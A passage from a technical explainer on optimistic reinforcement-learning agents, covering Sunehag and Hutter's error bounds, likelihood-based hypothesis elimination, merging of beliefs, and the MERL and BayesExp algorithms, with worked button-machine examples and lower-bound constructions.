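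The procrastinating agent knows its environment perfectly, so no observation ever contradicts its hypothesis, yet it never receives the reward it was planning for. For such an agent, the equality in the optimality proof would be false. Small deviations from geometric discounting, such as slight rounding of the discount factors, are less serious. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss they can cause, so they don't put the agent at risk of waiting forever.

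The lemma also fails if hypotheses are added partway through, because a new one may be better than the current choice even when no observation has contradicted that choice. This causes some extra errors for agents that add hypotheses over time.

### How many mistakes the agent can make

The point from which the agent acts optimally can be very far away, and then acting optimally from there on isn't worth much. Suppose the left button gives a reward of 0.5, and the agent has two hypotheses about the right button. Under both, the right button gives 0.5 on each of the first 1,000 presses. After that, it gives 1 forever under one hypothesis and 0 forever under the other. The optimistic agent values the right button very slightly more, so it presses that one. If the bad hypothesis is true, the agent only discovers this at step 1,001.

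But most of those steps did no harm, because the right button gave as much reward as the left one. At k steps before the bad press, the gap is 0.5 × 0.9^k, which is above 0.1 only for k up to 15. The agent therefore makes 16 ε-errors, at steps 986 to 1,001. If the change came after a million presses, the agent would still make 16 errors, only later.

The general bound follows the same reasoning. Suppose that no observation contradicts the agent's current hypothesis during the next ℓ steps. Then the agent receives the predicted rewards for ℓ steps, and only the rewards after that can disappoint. These are worth at most γ^ℓ/(1−γ). Since the predicted value was at least V*(μ, h), the gap is at most γ^ℓ/(1−γ). Setting this equal to ε gives

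ℓ = log(ε(1−γ)) / log γ

rounded up to a whole number. So the agent can make an ε-error only if a contradiction of its current hypothesis is at most ℓ steps away, counting the step that brings the contradiction. There are at most |M| − 1 such contradictions, and each of them accounts for at most ℓ errors. Because −log γ is at least 1−γ, Sunehag and Hutter can replace ℓ by a slightly larger but simpler expression. The number of ε-errors is then at most

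(|M| − 1) × (−log(ε(1−γ))) / (1−γ)

where log is the natural logarithm. (When ε is close to the maximum value, this expression can fall below 1, and it is safer to use the rounded ℓ.)

With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and three environments, the formula gives 2 × 4.605/0.1, or about 92. Using ℓ = 44 directly gives 88. The agent in the example made only six errors, partly because one hypothesis failed on the first press and the other on the sixth. The bound allows for two separate stretches of 44 errors each.

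Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 only raises the bound from 92 to 138, because ε appears inside a logarithm. A longer horizon has a larger effect, raising the bound to about 921 when γ = 0.99 and ε is 1% of the maximum value. An agent with γ = 0 maximizes only the next reward, so each error immediately contradicts the hypothesis it was following, and it makes at most |M| − 1 errors.

For ε = 0, the formula gives no bound because the logarithm goes to infinity, so eventual optimality needs its own proof. For a given list, the agent acts perfectly after some step, but the length of the list doesn't determine how late that step can be.

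### Why the bound grows with the number of hypotheses

The bound on errors is about a million times as large for a list of a million environments as for a list of two. For some lists, no agent can guarantee far fewer errors.

Suppose a machine has N buttons and there are N hypotheses about it. Under hypothesis k, button k gives a reward of 1 on every press and the others give nothing. Pressing a wrong button rules out only that button's hypothesis. With γ = 0.9, the value gap before a wrong press is at least 1. In any fixed order, the rewarding button may come last, so an agent can make N − 1 errors before finding it. An agent that tries the buttons in a random order still makes (N − 1)/2 errors on average. The optimistic agent makes N − 1 errors in the worst case, which is as good as any fixed order.

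The agent makes only one error per hypothesis here, while the bound allows about 46 with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. A harder version of the machine comes close to the bound. Suppose the right button gives no reward until the 44th press in a row, then gives reward 1 for as long as the agent keeps pressing it. An agent needs 44 presses to rule out one button. Switching to the right button at any time would be worth 10 × 0.9^43, or about 0.108. If the agent tries the right button last, its actual policy is worth almost nothing for most of the search, so nearly every step is an ε-error. With 100 buttons, the agent makes 4,332 errors, and the formula allows 4,559. No agent can avoid them, so in general the bound must depend on both the number of hypotheses and the horizon.

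Lattimore and colleagues prove that the dependence on N is unavoidable for random environments, using a similar class of N environments in which a different action is slightly better than the rest each time. They also note that such a bound can be very weak for classes with more structure. In a Markov decision process, learning what one action does in one state rules out a large part of the class. Bounds that count reusable laws instead of whole environments take advantage of this.

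Optimism itself can also lead an agent to choose poor actions for a long time. *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) constructs a problem in which the reward for an action is a small linear term plus a large bonus that may or may not exist. If the bonus doesn't exist, an optimistic agent keeps looking for it, choosing actions that earn little from the linear term, and takes a number of steps exponential in the problem's dimension to conclude that it isn't there. An agent that ignored the bonus would do better in this case, but it would miss the bonus whenever there was one, so it could not have a guarantee that covers the whole class. Ignoring the bonus may still be a good choice for a designer who thinks it unlikely, and the paper recommends giving up optimism for a more modest goal.

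### Conservative and liberal agents

Sunehag and Hutter call the agent described so far conservative, because it keeps its hypothesis until an observation contradicts it. A liberal agent reruns step 1 of the algorithm at every time step and may switch to any pair with the highest value at that point. The time-consistency lemma implies that the conservative agent's current pair always has the highest value, so the two agents can differ only when several pairs tie for it.

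The conservative agent needs less planning because it chooses a pair at most |M| times. The liberal agent may seem riskier because it can choose a new pair at every step, so it might keep switching plans without completing any.

For example, suppose there are two hypotheses about a machine with two buttons. Under the first, the left button gives no reward on its first four presses and a reward of 1 on every later press, and the right button never gives a reward. Under the second, the buttons are reversed. Always pressing left under the first hypothesis and always pressing right under the second are both worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.56. Once a liberal agent has pressed left and received nothing, the left button's rewards are one step closer, so pressing left is worth 7.29 while pressing right is still worth 6.56. The agent therefore keeps pressing left until the fifth press, which either gives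 a reward or doesn't. An agent that alternated between the buttons would need nine or ten presses to see a reward of 1.

Ties can persist in other cases, but switching is then harmless. Let U be the highest predicted value on the list at some step, r the reward that follows, and U′ the highest predicted value at the next step. If that reward and observation don't contradict the hypothesis the agent is using, the lemma implies

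U = r + γU′

whichever of the tied pairs the agent chose. Applying this equation n times shows that U equals the discounted sum of the next n rewards plus γ^n times a later predicted value. Predicted values are never above 1/(1−γ), so this last term shrinks to 0 as n grows. After the last contradiction, the rewards that the agent receives therefore add up to exactly U, which is at least V*(μ, h). Sunehag and Hutter prove the same result in an appendix by showing that a series of optimistic choices, made one at a time, adds up to an optimistic plan for the whole future.

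The equation also means that no hypothesis can keep the agent waiting forever. If the reward is 0, the predicted value must rise by a factor of 1/0.9 at the next step, and it can't exceed 10. A hypothesis whose best policy is worth 5 can therefore predict at most six zeros in a row before some reward. This limit doesn't apply to the procrastinating agent, because its discounting doesn't obey the equation.

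According to the appendix, this agreement between predicted and actual value need not extend to policies the agent doesn't follow. The surviving environments all match the true one along the agent's path but may differ completely elsewhere, so the highest predicted value of another policy may be far above its true value.

The error bound also holds for liberal agents. Sunehag and Hutter add an imaginary environment that behaves at each step like the hypothesis the liberal agent is using. The liberal agent is then equivalent to a conservative agent that follows this combined environment. An observation contradicts the combined environment only when it contradicts the hypothesis in use, so there are no extra contradictions to count. In random environments, a hypothesis can stop being the most optimistic without any observation refuting it, and Sunehag and Hutter use only the liberal agent in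 that setting.

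## What changes when the environments are random?

In a random environment, an agent may never see a false hypothesis contradicted. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a machine has two buttons. The left button always gives a reward of 0.6, and the right button gives either 1 or 0 at random. Under the first hypothesis, the right button gives 1 with probability 0.8. Under the second, which is true, the probability is 0.5. Pressing right forever is worth 8 under the first hypothesis and 5 under the second, while pressing left forever is worth 6 under both. Both hypotheses give every finite sequence of ones and zeros a positive probability, so no sequence refutes either of them. An optimist that deletes only contradicted hypotheses therefore presses right forever. It expects 8 but gets 5 on average, when pressing left would give it 6, so its gap is 1 at every step.

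Sunehag and Hutter propose two remedies that leave the optimistic formula unchanged. If the true environment belongs to a known finite class, the agent can drop hypotheses that become too implausible. Otherwise, the agent can use a few broad beliefs that each give the true environment some weight from the start, so that data can correct them.

### Dropping implausible hypotheses

The likelihood of a hypothesis ν, written ν(h), is the probability that ν assigns to all the observations and rewards in the history h, given the agent's actions. It is the product of the probabilities that ν assigned to each observation and reward in turn. After every step, the agent permanently drops each hypothesis whose likelihood has fallen below z times the highest likelihood in the class, where z is a threshold between 0 and 1, and applies the optimistic rule to the rest.

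In the example, each reward of 1 multiplies the ratio of the false hypothesis's likelihood to the true one's by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each reward of 0 multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. One of each multiplies it by 0.64, or an average factor of 0.8 per press. Since 0.8²¹ is about 0.009, an agent with z = 0.01 drops the false hypothesis after roughly 21 presses. Six zeros in a row at the start would be enough, and a run of ones would delay it.

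The agent takes much longer to drop a hypothesis that is closer to the truth. If the hypothesis gives reward 1 a probability of 0.55, the agent needs roughly 916 presses to drop it. But an optimistic agent would never make them on this machine, because under that hypothesis pressing right is worth only 5.5 and pressing left is worth 6.

The agent could also compare each likelihood with a weighted average over the class, as BayesExp does. It would then drop hypotheses with low posterior probability. According to Sunehag and Hutter, the two rules differ only by a constant factor that depends on the weights.

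### The chance of losing the truth

Bad luck can make the agent drop the true environment. Suppose the right button gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, but this probability is 0.5 under the false hypothesis. Each reward of 0 then multiplies the false hypothesis's relative likelihood by 0.5/0.3, so ten zeros in a row make it about 165 times as likely as the true environment. An agent with z = 0.01 drops the true environment and presses left from then on, which leaves it 1 below the best value. It can't discover the error, because the left button gives 0.6 under both hypotheses.

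To bound the probability of such an accident, let Z be the likelihood of one false hypothesis divided by the likelihood of the truth. Z starts at 1. In the first example, the next press multiplies Z by 1.6 or by 0.4, each with true probability ½, so the average factor is 1. In general, the average factor is at most 1, because multiplying each factor by the true probability of its outcome gives the probability that the false hypothesis assigns to that outcome, and these probabilities add up to at most 1.

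Z therefore behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1, plays a game that is at best fair, and cannot go into debt. If the gambler stops on reaching 100, their average wealth is still never above 1, so the probability of having reached 100 is at most 1/100. Probabilists call a quantity with constant expected value a martingale. Doob's martingale inequality generalizes the gambler argument to show that the probability that Z ever reaches 1/z is at most z.

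The agent drops the truth only if some false hypothesis becomes 1/z times as likely. There are |M| − 1 false hypotheses, each with a probability of at most z of ever doing so. The true environment therefore stays in the class forever with probability at least

1 − z(|M| − 1)

With z = 0.01 and ten environments, the probability of keeping the true environment is at least 1 − z(|M| − 1) = 0.91. Sunehag and Hutter state this bound in their theorem, but in both the 2012 and 2015 versions the last line of the proof misprints it as z(|M| − 1). That expression, which is 0.09 here, is the bound on the probability of excluding the true environment.

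A smaller z makes it less likely that the agent loses the truth, but the agent then keeps false hypotheses longer. For a class of ten environments and a true payoff probability of 0.5, the trade-off looks like this:

| z | Truth survives with probability at least | Presses to drop "0.8" | Presses to drop "0.55" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 13 | 596 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 21 | 916 |
| 0.001 | 0.991 | 31 | 1,375 |
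| 0.0001 | 0.9991 | 41 | 1,833 |

The number of presses grows only with the logarithm of 1/z, so extra safety requires fairly few additional presses. For a class of a million environments, the agent needs z ≈ 0.00000009 to keep the guarantee at 0.91, and it then drops the "0.8" hypothesis after about 73 presses instead of 21. With infinitely many hypotheses, no positive z gives a useful bound, and the rule fails over the class of all computable environments.

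### What the surviving hypotheses predict

Some false hypotheses may stay above the threshold forever. By a theorem of Doob's, the ratio Z converges to some finite number with probability 1. If this number is 0, Z eventually falls below z and the agent drops the hypothesis. If it is positive, the factors by which Z changes must approach 1, which means that the hypothesis and the truth give almost the same probability to what happens. The "0.8" hypothesis can't meet this condition while the agent keeps pressing right, because every press multiplies Z by 1.6 or 0.4.

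The agent's values depend on the whole future, so agreement about the next observation is not enough. The total variation distance is a stronger measure of agreement. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two hypotheses assign to the same event, including events that concern the whole infinite future. A hypothesis merges with the truth if its distance from the truth, recomputed after each observation, converges to 0.

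David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that a hypothesis merges with the truth, with probability 1, if it gives positive probability to every event that has positive true probability. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that this condition, absolute continuity, is also essentially necessary. But many hypotheses in a finite class don't satisfy it, so Hutter proved a version without it in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009). For any hypothesis, with probability 1, either its likelihood ratio Z converges to 0 or the hypothesis merges with the truth.

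To see what the generalization adds, suppose the first press on the right button turns on a green or a red light, with probability ½ each. A false hypothesis is correct about everything that follows a green light, but after a red light it predicts a payoff probability of 0.8 when the true one is 0.5. Blackwell and Dubins' theorem doesn't apply, because the event "red light, and then half of all presses pay in the long run" has a true probability of ½ and a probability of 0 under the hypothesis. Hutter's theorem does apply, and it implies that an agent that keeps pressing right will drop the hypothesis if the light is red, while the hypothesis will merge if the light is green.

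The agent can't identify its environment from merging alone. Hutter describes a hypothesis whose payoff probability oscillates around the true one by ever smaller amounts. A learner that always picks the hypothesis with the best combination of simplicity and fit can switch between this one and the truth forever. The switching does little harm, because by then the two make almost the same predictions.

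If the total variation distance between two environments under some policy is d, that policy's values in them differ by at most d/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, a distance of 0.01 means a difference of at most 0.1. This holds only for the policy that produced the data, so a surviving hypothesis may be completely wrong about actions the agent no longer takes.

So merging is not enough to make an agent act well. Hutter shows that the single hypothesis with the best combination of simplicity and fit eventually predicts the correct value for any fixed policy. But he adds that following the policy that looks best under that hypothesis is often a bad idea, because the agent doesn't explore properly.

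### Why agreement is enough for an optimist

In deterministic environments, the optimist eventually receives the value it predicts, which is at least the best attainable value. The same reasoning works for random environments, but it has to account for hypotheses that may stop being the most optimistic without becoming implausible.

Suppose the left button always pays 0.4. The first press on the right button pays nothing and turns on a green or a red light, with probability ½ each. Under hypothesis A, the right button then pays 1 forever if the light is green and 0 forever if it is red. Under hypothesis B, it then pays 0.45 forever in both cases. With γ = 0.9, the best policy under A is to press right once, then keep pressing right if the light is green and press left if it is red. This is worth 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 4) = 6.3. The best policy under B is worth only 4.05, so the optimistic agent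 follows A. If the light turns red, both hypotheses still fit the data equally well, but the best policy is now worth 4 under A and 4.5 under B. The agent has to switch to B, so it must choose its hypothesis again at every step, as the liberal agent does.

Let U(h) be the highest value that any remaining hypothesis predicts after history h. In the deterministic case, U was equal to the next reward plus γ times the next U. In the random case, as long as the agent drops no more hypotheses,

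U(h) ≤ E[ r + γU(h′) ]

where r is the next reward, h′ is the history after it, and the expectation uses the probabilities of the hypothesis that the agent is following at h. The reason is that this hypothesis expects r plus γ times its own best value at h′, and U(h′) is at least as high as that. In the example, 6.3 is less than 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 4.5) = 6.525. The difference comes from the chance to switch to B after a red light.

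Now imagine an environment ν̂ that behaves, at each history, like the hypothesis the agent is following there. Applying the inequality again and again shows that the optimist's policy π° is worth at least U(h) in ν̂. The true environment μ is among the remaining hypotheses, so U(h) is at least V*(μ, h). Together,

V(π°, ν̂, h) ≥ U(h) ≥ V*(μ, h)

So the optimistic agent would do well enough in ν̂. If all the remaining hypotheses make nearly the same predictions as μ under π°, then ν̂ does too, because it is made of pieces of them. In that case, π° is worth almost as much in μ as in ν̂, so it is nearly optimal in μ.

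Sunehag and Hutter show that if the remaining hypotheses' values for π° never differ by more than e, the gap is at most e + e/(1−γ), which is 11e when γ = 0.9. The second term arises because the agent may switch hypotheses at every step, and each switch can introduce an error of up to e.

The lemma requires agreement after every continuation of the history, which merging doesn't guarantee. A hypothesis can merge with the truth and still be wrong about what follows some very unlikely run of rewards. But such runs become so improbable that they hardly affect the expected values, so the conclusion still holds.

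For any finite class M of random environments that contains the true one, the optimistic agent's gap provably converges to 0 with probability at least 1 − z(|M| − 1). This is strong asymptotic optimality, except that it may fail with a small probability that the designer controls by choosing z. The gap eventually becomes exactly 0 in the deterministic case, but here it may only approach 0, because the surviving hypotheses can keep differing slightly from the true environment.

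### Beliefs that the agent never drops

Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic AIXI*, used the same formula under a different assumption. The agent has a finite set of beliefs, and each belief ξ dominates the true environment μ: for some positive number c,

ξ(h) ≥ c · μ(h) for every history h

A Bayes mixture that gives μ a prior weight of w satisfies this with c = w. The likelihood ratio of such a belief never falls below c, so it can't converge to 0. The belief therefore merges with the truth with probability 1, and the agent doesn't need to drop anything.

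In the first example, the hypothesis that the right button gives a reward with probability 0.8 doesn't dominate the truth, because its likelihood ratio shrinks to 0. But a belief that starts with half its weight on 0.8 and half on 0.5 dominates the truth. After 21 presses with typical results, the weight on 0.8 is below 1%, and the belief's probability of a reward is 0.503.

The number c can be very small when the belief covers a huge class, but this matters less for short-term predictions. Hutter shows that if all hypotheses are deterministic and the learner predicts by weighted majority vote, it makes at most log₂(1/w) wrong predictions about the next observation, where w is the weight of the true hypothesis. If w is one in a million, the learner makes at most about 20 mistakes. There is no such limit for predictions about the whole future, because a false hypothesis may predict a change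 that is still arbitrarily far off.

Sunehag and Hutter prove two convergence theorems. The first covers an agent with a single belief ξ, such as AIXI. If ξ dominates μ, and if from some step on

V*(ξ, hₜ) ≥ V*(μ, hₜ)

then the agent's gap converges to 0 with probability 1. The proof is short. Since ξ merges with μ, the agent's policy is worth almost the same in both. In ξ it is worth V*(ξ, hₜ), because the agent chose it as the best policy there, and by assumption this is at least V*(μ, hₜ).

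The second theorem covers a finite set of beliefs, all of which must dominate μ. From some step on, at least one of them must predict a value of at least V*(μ, hₜ), but which one does so can change from step to step. The conclusion is the same, and the proof uses the near-optimality lemma to handle these changes.

Dominance alone isn't enough for either theorem. On the six-state line, the averager's even-odds belief dominated both environments, but in the good environment the averager predicted only 0 when 3.1 was attainable.

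### Can one favorable prior make up for a bad one?

Suppose an optimist has the averager's belief and a second one that puts 80% on the good environment. Under the second belief, the walk to the right end is worth 0.8 × 3.12 − 0.2 × 6.13 ≈ 1.3. This is more than the 0 for staying, so the optimist sets off. An agent that averaged the two beliefs would stay at the start forever, because the average puts 65% on the good environment, just below the roughly 66% an averager needs to set off.

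The favorable belief can predict too little at the start and still meet the theorem's condition. Here it initially predicts 1.3, when 3.1 is attainable. But once the agent has reached the right end, both beliefs give the true environment all their weight and predict exactly the best attainable value from then on, so the condition is met in both environments. The designer therefore can't check the condition from the priors alone, because it depends on what the agent later observes.

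A belief that is too pessimistic does no harm in such a set, because it doesn't affect the maximum, but one that is too favorable makes the agent lose reward for a while. In the first example, suppose the designer adds a belief that puts 99% of its weight on the right button giving a reward with probability 0.8. The optimistic agent then typically presses right about 30 times before it settles on the left button, or about 70 times if the belief favors 0.8 by a million to one. If the belief puts all its weight on 0.8, it no longer dominates the truth, and the agent presses right forever because it never drops a belief.

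For AIXI, choosing a prior means choosing a programming language, or universal Turing machine. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller to single out natural machines. He gave each machine a probability based on how short a program other machines need to simulate it, and looked for a distribution that this process leaves unchanged, but none exists. Sunehag and Hutter suggest choosing several machines that seem natural, such as ones based on C, Haskell or the lambda calculus, and giving the optimist all the resulting priors. Each of these priors dominates every computable environment, so the first condition of the theorem holds automatically. Sunehag and Hutter claim only that this makes the choice less arbitrary.

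Optimism protects the agent against a single bad choice of prior. An optimist that holds both the dogmatic prior and the ordinary universal prior it was built from ignores the threat of hell and behaves exactly like AIXI with the ordinary prior. But AIXI with the ordinary prior can also stop exploring too early, and adding the dogmatic prior doesn't prevent this. To help, the second prior has to assign higher value to what the first one undervalues.

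No finite set of universal priors can do this in every computable environment. If one could, the theorem for several beliefs would imply that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal over all of them, and Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent is. So for any choice of machines, there is some computable environment in which the predictions of all the priors keep falling below what the agent could attain. Sunehag and Hutter expect only that the optimist will succeed in a broader range of environments than an agent with one prior, because the optimist's conditions are milder.

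## How many mistakes can be guaranteed when the environments are random?

The optimistic agent for random environments approaches the best attainable value, but its theorem doesn't limit how many ε-errors it makes on the way. Sunehag and Hutter left that problem for future work in 2012. A year later, Lattimore and colleagues solved it for any finite class of N random environments, with the algorithm MERL. With high probability, MERL makes at most on the order of

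N / (ε²(1−γ)³)

ε-errors, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do much better in general. But MERL is not an optimist. Sunehag and Hutter later built an optimistic agent that tests its hypotheses in the same way, and they could prove the bound only for γ = 0, where the agent cares about nothing beyond the next reward.

### Testing a hypothesis when nothing recurs

MBIE and UCRL test hypotheses by counting how often each transition occurs. When no history recurs, no count exceeds 1, and a single outcome is weak evidence about a probability.

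The agent can still pool evidence from different situations. *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning* (Diuk, Li and Leffler, 2009) shows how to do this for one-step predictions. In this problem, k meteorologists each give a probability of rain every morning, and one of them always gives the correct one. The learner must either give a forecast that is accurate to within ε or admit that it doesn't know, in which case it sees whether it rains.

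No two days need be alike, so the learner can't count how often it rains in given conditions. Instead, it adds up each meteorologist's squared errors, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. If the true probability is y and the forecast is p, the squared error is on average

(p − y)² + y(1 − y)

The second term is the same for everyone, so the meteorologist whose probabilities are always correct has the smallest error on average. On a day with a 0.5 chance of rain, a forecast of 0.8 has an average squared error of 0.34, and the correct forecast has one of 0.25. The learner compares the meteorologists in pairs, using only days on which their forecasts differed noticeably, and drops the one with the larger error after enough such days. Diuk and colleagues proved that the learner says "I don't know" at most on the order of (k/ε²)·ln(k/δ) times, and that no learner can improve on this by more than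 a constant factor. In the adaptive version, the meteorologists may themselves still be learning.

MERL extends this idea from tomorrow's weather to the discounted reward over many steps, called the return. Each hypothesis predicts the return of a policy, and the agent follows the policy and compares the prediction with the return it received. If the expected return in the true environment is 5, the agent may get 4 or 6, but over many trials these errors average out to 0, even if each trial starts from a different history.

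The likelihood threshold from the previous section also pools evidence, by multiplying probabilities. Sunehag and Hutter believe that an optimistic agent using it satisfies a similar error bound, but they switched to MERL's test because the bound is proved for that test.

### How MERL works

MERL needs the list of N hypotheses, the accuracy ε and the allowed failure probability δ. It looks ahead

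d = ln(8 / (ε(1−γ))) / (1−γ)

steps, which is far enough that all later rewards together are worth at most ε/8. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, d is about 67. MERL then repeats the following steps:

1. Take the best policy of each surviving hypothesis, and compute what every surviving hypothesis predicts for its return over the next d steps. Find the policy for which the highest and lowest predictions are furthest apart, and call the difference Δ.
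2. If Δ is at most ε/4, exploit. Take one step of the best policy for the first surviving hypothesis on the list, and go back to step 1.
3. If Δ is more than ε/4, explore. Follow the policy from step 1 for d steps and record the return R.
4. Score the two hypotheses that disagreed. The one with the high prediction gets (1−γ)(prediction − R), and the one with the low prediction gets (1−γ)(R − prediction).
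5. Drop a hypothesis if the sum of its scores over n exploration phases reaches √(2n·ln(n/δ₁)), where δ₁ is a small fraction of δ. Go back to step 1.

MERL keeps separate sums for large and small disagreements, and it checks them only when n reaches certain values.

In the machine from the previous section, γ = 0.9, the left button always gives a reward of 0.6, and the right button gives a reward of 1 at random. The false hypothesis puts the probability of that random reward at 0.8, and the true one at 0.5. Both predict the same return for pressing left. For pressing right over 67 steps, the false hypothesis predicts a return of 7.99 and the true one predicts 5.00, so Δ is about 3 and MERL presses right 67 times.

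The return averages 5.00, so on average the sum for the false hypothesis grows by about 0.3 per phase, while the sum for the true one doesn't grow. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the false hypothesis's sum after 100 phases is about 30, below the threshold of about 53. But the sum grows in proportion to n and the threshold only slightly faster than √n, so the sum reaches the threshold after about 345 phases. MERL then drops the false hypothesis and presses left from then on.

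That takes about 23,000 presses on the right button, nearly all of them ε-errors. The likelihood test with z = 0.01 needed about 21. MERL's test is slow partly because it uses only the discounted sum of the rewards. Its threshold also allows for returns that vary much more than they do on this machine.

A test based on returns only requires a hypothesis to recommend a policy and predict its return. The hypothesis doesn't have to predict observations, which may be extremely complicated and unrelated to reward. Sunehag and Hutter say that including observations makes better use of the data, but they don't take a definite position on which test is preferable.

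### Why the number of errors is limited

The proof for MERL rests on three lemmas.

The first is that MERL probably never drops the true environment. The true environment's scores are 0 on average and at most 1 in size, so their sum is a martingale. Azuma's inequality, a standard bound on how far such a sum is likely to drift, gives a probability of at most δ₁/n that it reaches the threshold at phase n. The sum of δ₁/n over every n is infinite, so MERL doesn't check after every phase. For N = 10, it waits each time until n has grown by about 9%. The probabilities then have a finite sum, and Lattimore and colleagues choose δ₁ so that the probability of ever losing the true environment is at most δ/4.

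The next lemma limits the number of exploration phases. As long as the true environment has not been eliminated, its prediction lies between the highest and lowest predictions, so at least one of the two extreme hypotheses is wrong by at least Δ/2. The high one can only overestimate and the low one can only underestimate, so neither has a negative score on average, and errors in different phases can't cancel out.

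The agent doesn't know which of the two hypotheses was wrong. A false hypothesis may be wrong in only a few of its phases, and the accurate phases raise the threshold without adding to the sum. Lattimore and colleagues use an averaging argument to show that this can't happen to all the false hypotheses at once. If there are too many phases, at least one hypothesis has been wrong so often that MERL would already have dropped it.

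The remaining lemma covers errors outside the exploration phases. When MERL exploits, each policy that might be best has nearly the same value under all the surviving hypotheses, so the policy MERL picks is within 5ε/8 of the best one. But MERL follows that policy only until the next exploration phase, and the gap also includes future mistakes. MERL can therefore make an ε-error while still choosing good actions if it is about to start a low-reward exploration phase.

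These errors occur only when exploration has a substantial probability of starting within the next d steps. If that probability is high often enough, exploration almost certainly starts, and the previous lemma limits how often it can start. This third argument would be unnecessary if the error count included only steps where the agent chooses a poor action.

Every ε-error therefore falls either in an exploration phase or in a stretch of d steps that begins with an error during exploitation. The bound is d times the total number of these phases and stretches.

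### How large the bound is, and what it is good for

For N = 10, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bound for deterministic environments is 414 errors, while the leading factor in the bound for MERL, N/(ε²(1−γ)³), is a million. The full MERL bound also contains logarithms and constants as large as 2¹⁶ = 65,536. With δ = 0.05, it comes to about 4 × 10¹⁵ errors, more than an agent taking a million steps per second could make in a century.

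The bound is far too loose to predict how many errors MERL will make. On the two-button machine, where N = 2, it allows about 6 × 10¹⁴ errors, while MERL makes about 23,000.

The bound's main use is to show that the number of mistakes has a limit and what that limit depends on. The environments may be arbitrarily complicated and never return to the same situation, but only their number affects the limit. The bound holds for every environment in the class, so a designer doesn't need to know which one is real to rely on it.

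The formula also shows how the problem gets harder. Twice as many hypotheses allow about twice as many errors, and halving ε allows about four times as many. The factor 1/(1−γ)³ looks worse than it is, because a longer horizon also raises the maximum value, so a fixed ε becomes a stricter demand. If ε is instead a fixed fraction e of the maximum value 1/(1−γ), the leading factor becomes

N / (e²(1−γ))

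With e = 1%, increasing γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the bound on the number of mistakes from one million to ten million. With ε fixed at 0.1, the same change would raise it to one billion.

The bound limits the number of errors but not the harm they do, and an agent that has ruined its prospects can make few further errors. The bound also doesn't cover computation time. Finding the best policies would take time exponential in the horizon, even if the agent could look up any probability instantly.

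*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) gives a much smaller bound for the same problem, using an agent called BayesExp. The agent explores when some surviving hypothesis and the Bayes mixture make sufficiently different predictions about the next d steps, and otherwise follows the Bayes-optimal policy. It measures this difference by total variation distance, so the comparison covers observations as well as rewards.

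BayesExp adds the square of this distance to a counter for each hypothesis, and drops a hypothesis when its counter passes a fixed limit. The exploration phases are easy to count because each one adds at least a minimum amount to the counter of some surviving hypothesis. The true environment's counter probably stays below the limit, because the mixture's predictions quickly approach the true probabilities. BayesExp avoids the step that made MERL's proof difficult, which was working out from noisy returns which of two hypotheses was wrong.

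With the same numbers as before, the bound for BayesExp is about 2.7 × 10¹⁰, which is more than 100,000 times smaller than MERL's but still far too large to be a realistic estimate. Lattimore and Hutter also show that BayesExp adapts when the environment is easier than the worst case, which they count as an advantage over MERL.

### Why no algorithm can do much better

A better algorithm could reduce the constants and logarithms, but not the factor N/(ε²(1−γ)³). The construction that shows this comes from Lattimore and Hutter's *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012), and the MERL article adapts it to a class of N environments. Each environment is a Markov decision process with four states:

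- **A waiting state**, where actions have no effect. The agent stays there for about 1/(1−γ) steps on average and then moves to the choice state.
- **A choice state**, where the agent picks one of N actions. Each leads to the good state or the bad state with probability ½, except for one action that leads to the good state slightly more often. Which action this is differs from one environment to the next.
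- **A good state**, which gives the maximum reward. The agent stays there for a time comparable to the horizon and then returns to the waiting state.
- **A bad state**, which works the same way but gives the minimum reward.

The special action's advantage in probability is on the order of ε(1−γ). The good state lasts about as long as the horizon, so its reward is worth about 1/(1−γ). The advantage in value is therefore on the order of ε, which is just large enough for a wrong choice to count as an error.

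To find the special action, the agent has to tell a fair coin from a slightly biased one. If the bias is b, this takes about 1/b² tosses. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, b is about 0.01, so the agent needs about 10,000 tries to test one action and about 100,000 to test ten. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved a lower bound of this form for bandits in 2004.

The last factor comes from the waiting state, where all actions have the same effect. If the agent will choose a poor action when it leaves, its policy is already worth less than the best one while it waits, so each waiting step can count as an ε-error. With about 10 waiting steps per choice, the 100,000 errors become a million, which equals the leading factor in MERL's bound. These figures leave out constants, including a factor of 16 by which the 2012 construction enlarges the advantage.

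The proof is harder than this suggests, because an agent could plan to choose well for most of its time in the waiting state and then switch to a worse choice just before leaving. The result holds for every policy, including those that depend on the whole history. An earlier lower bound by Strehl and colleagues covered only certain policies and had no waiting state.

In their 2014 article, Lattimore and Hutter strengthened the lower bound to

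N / (ε²(1−γ)³) × log(N/δ)

up to a constant. The upper bound for BayesExp exceeds this by only one factor of log(1/(ε(1−γ))), which is about 4.6 in the example. For a class about which the designer knows nothing except its size, the question of how many errors are unavoidable is therefore nearly settled. Much better guarantees have to come from structure in the class.

### Looking for disagreement instead of reward

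Sunehag and Hutter object that MERL explores options that cannot be best. This objection fits the text of the 2013 article, where MERL maximizes disagreement over policies in general. But the pseudo-code considers only policies that are best under at least one surviving hypothesis, so that version would never try an option that is not best under any of them.

Even with this restriction, MERL isn't optimistic. Suppose γ = 0 and two buttons each give a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Under hypothesis A, the first button gives 1 with probability 0.9 and the second never does. Under hypothesis B, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8. An optimistic agent presses the first button, because 0.9 is the highest prediction. MERL presses the second, because the two hypotheses' predictions differ by 0.8 for that button and only 0.3 for the first.

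Suppose both agents use MERL's exclusion test with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and MERL explores for one step at a time, since later rewards don't count. The results are roughly as follows.

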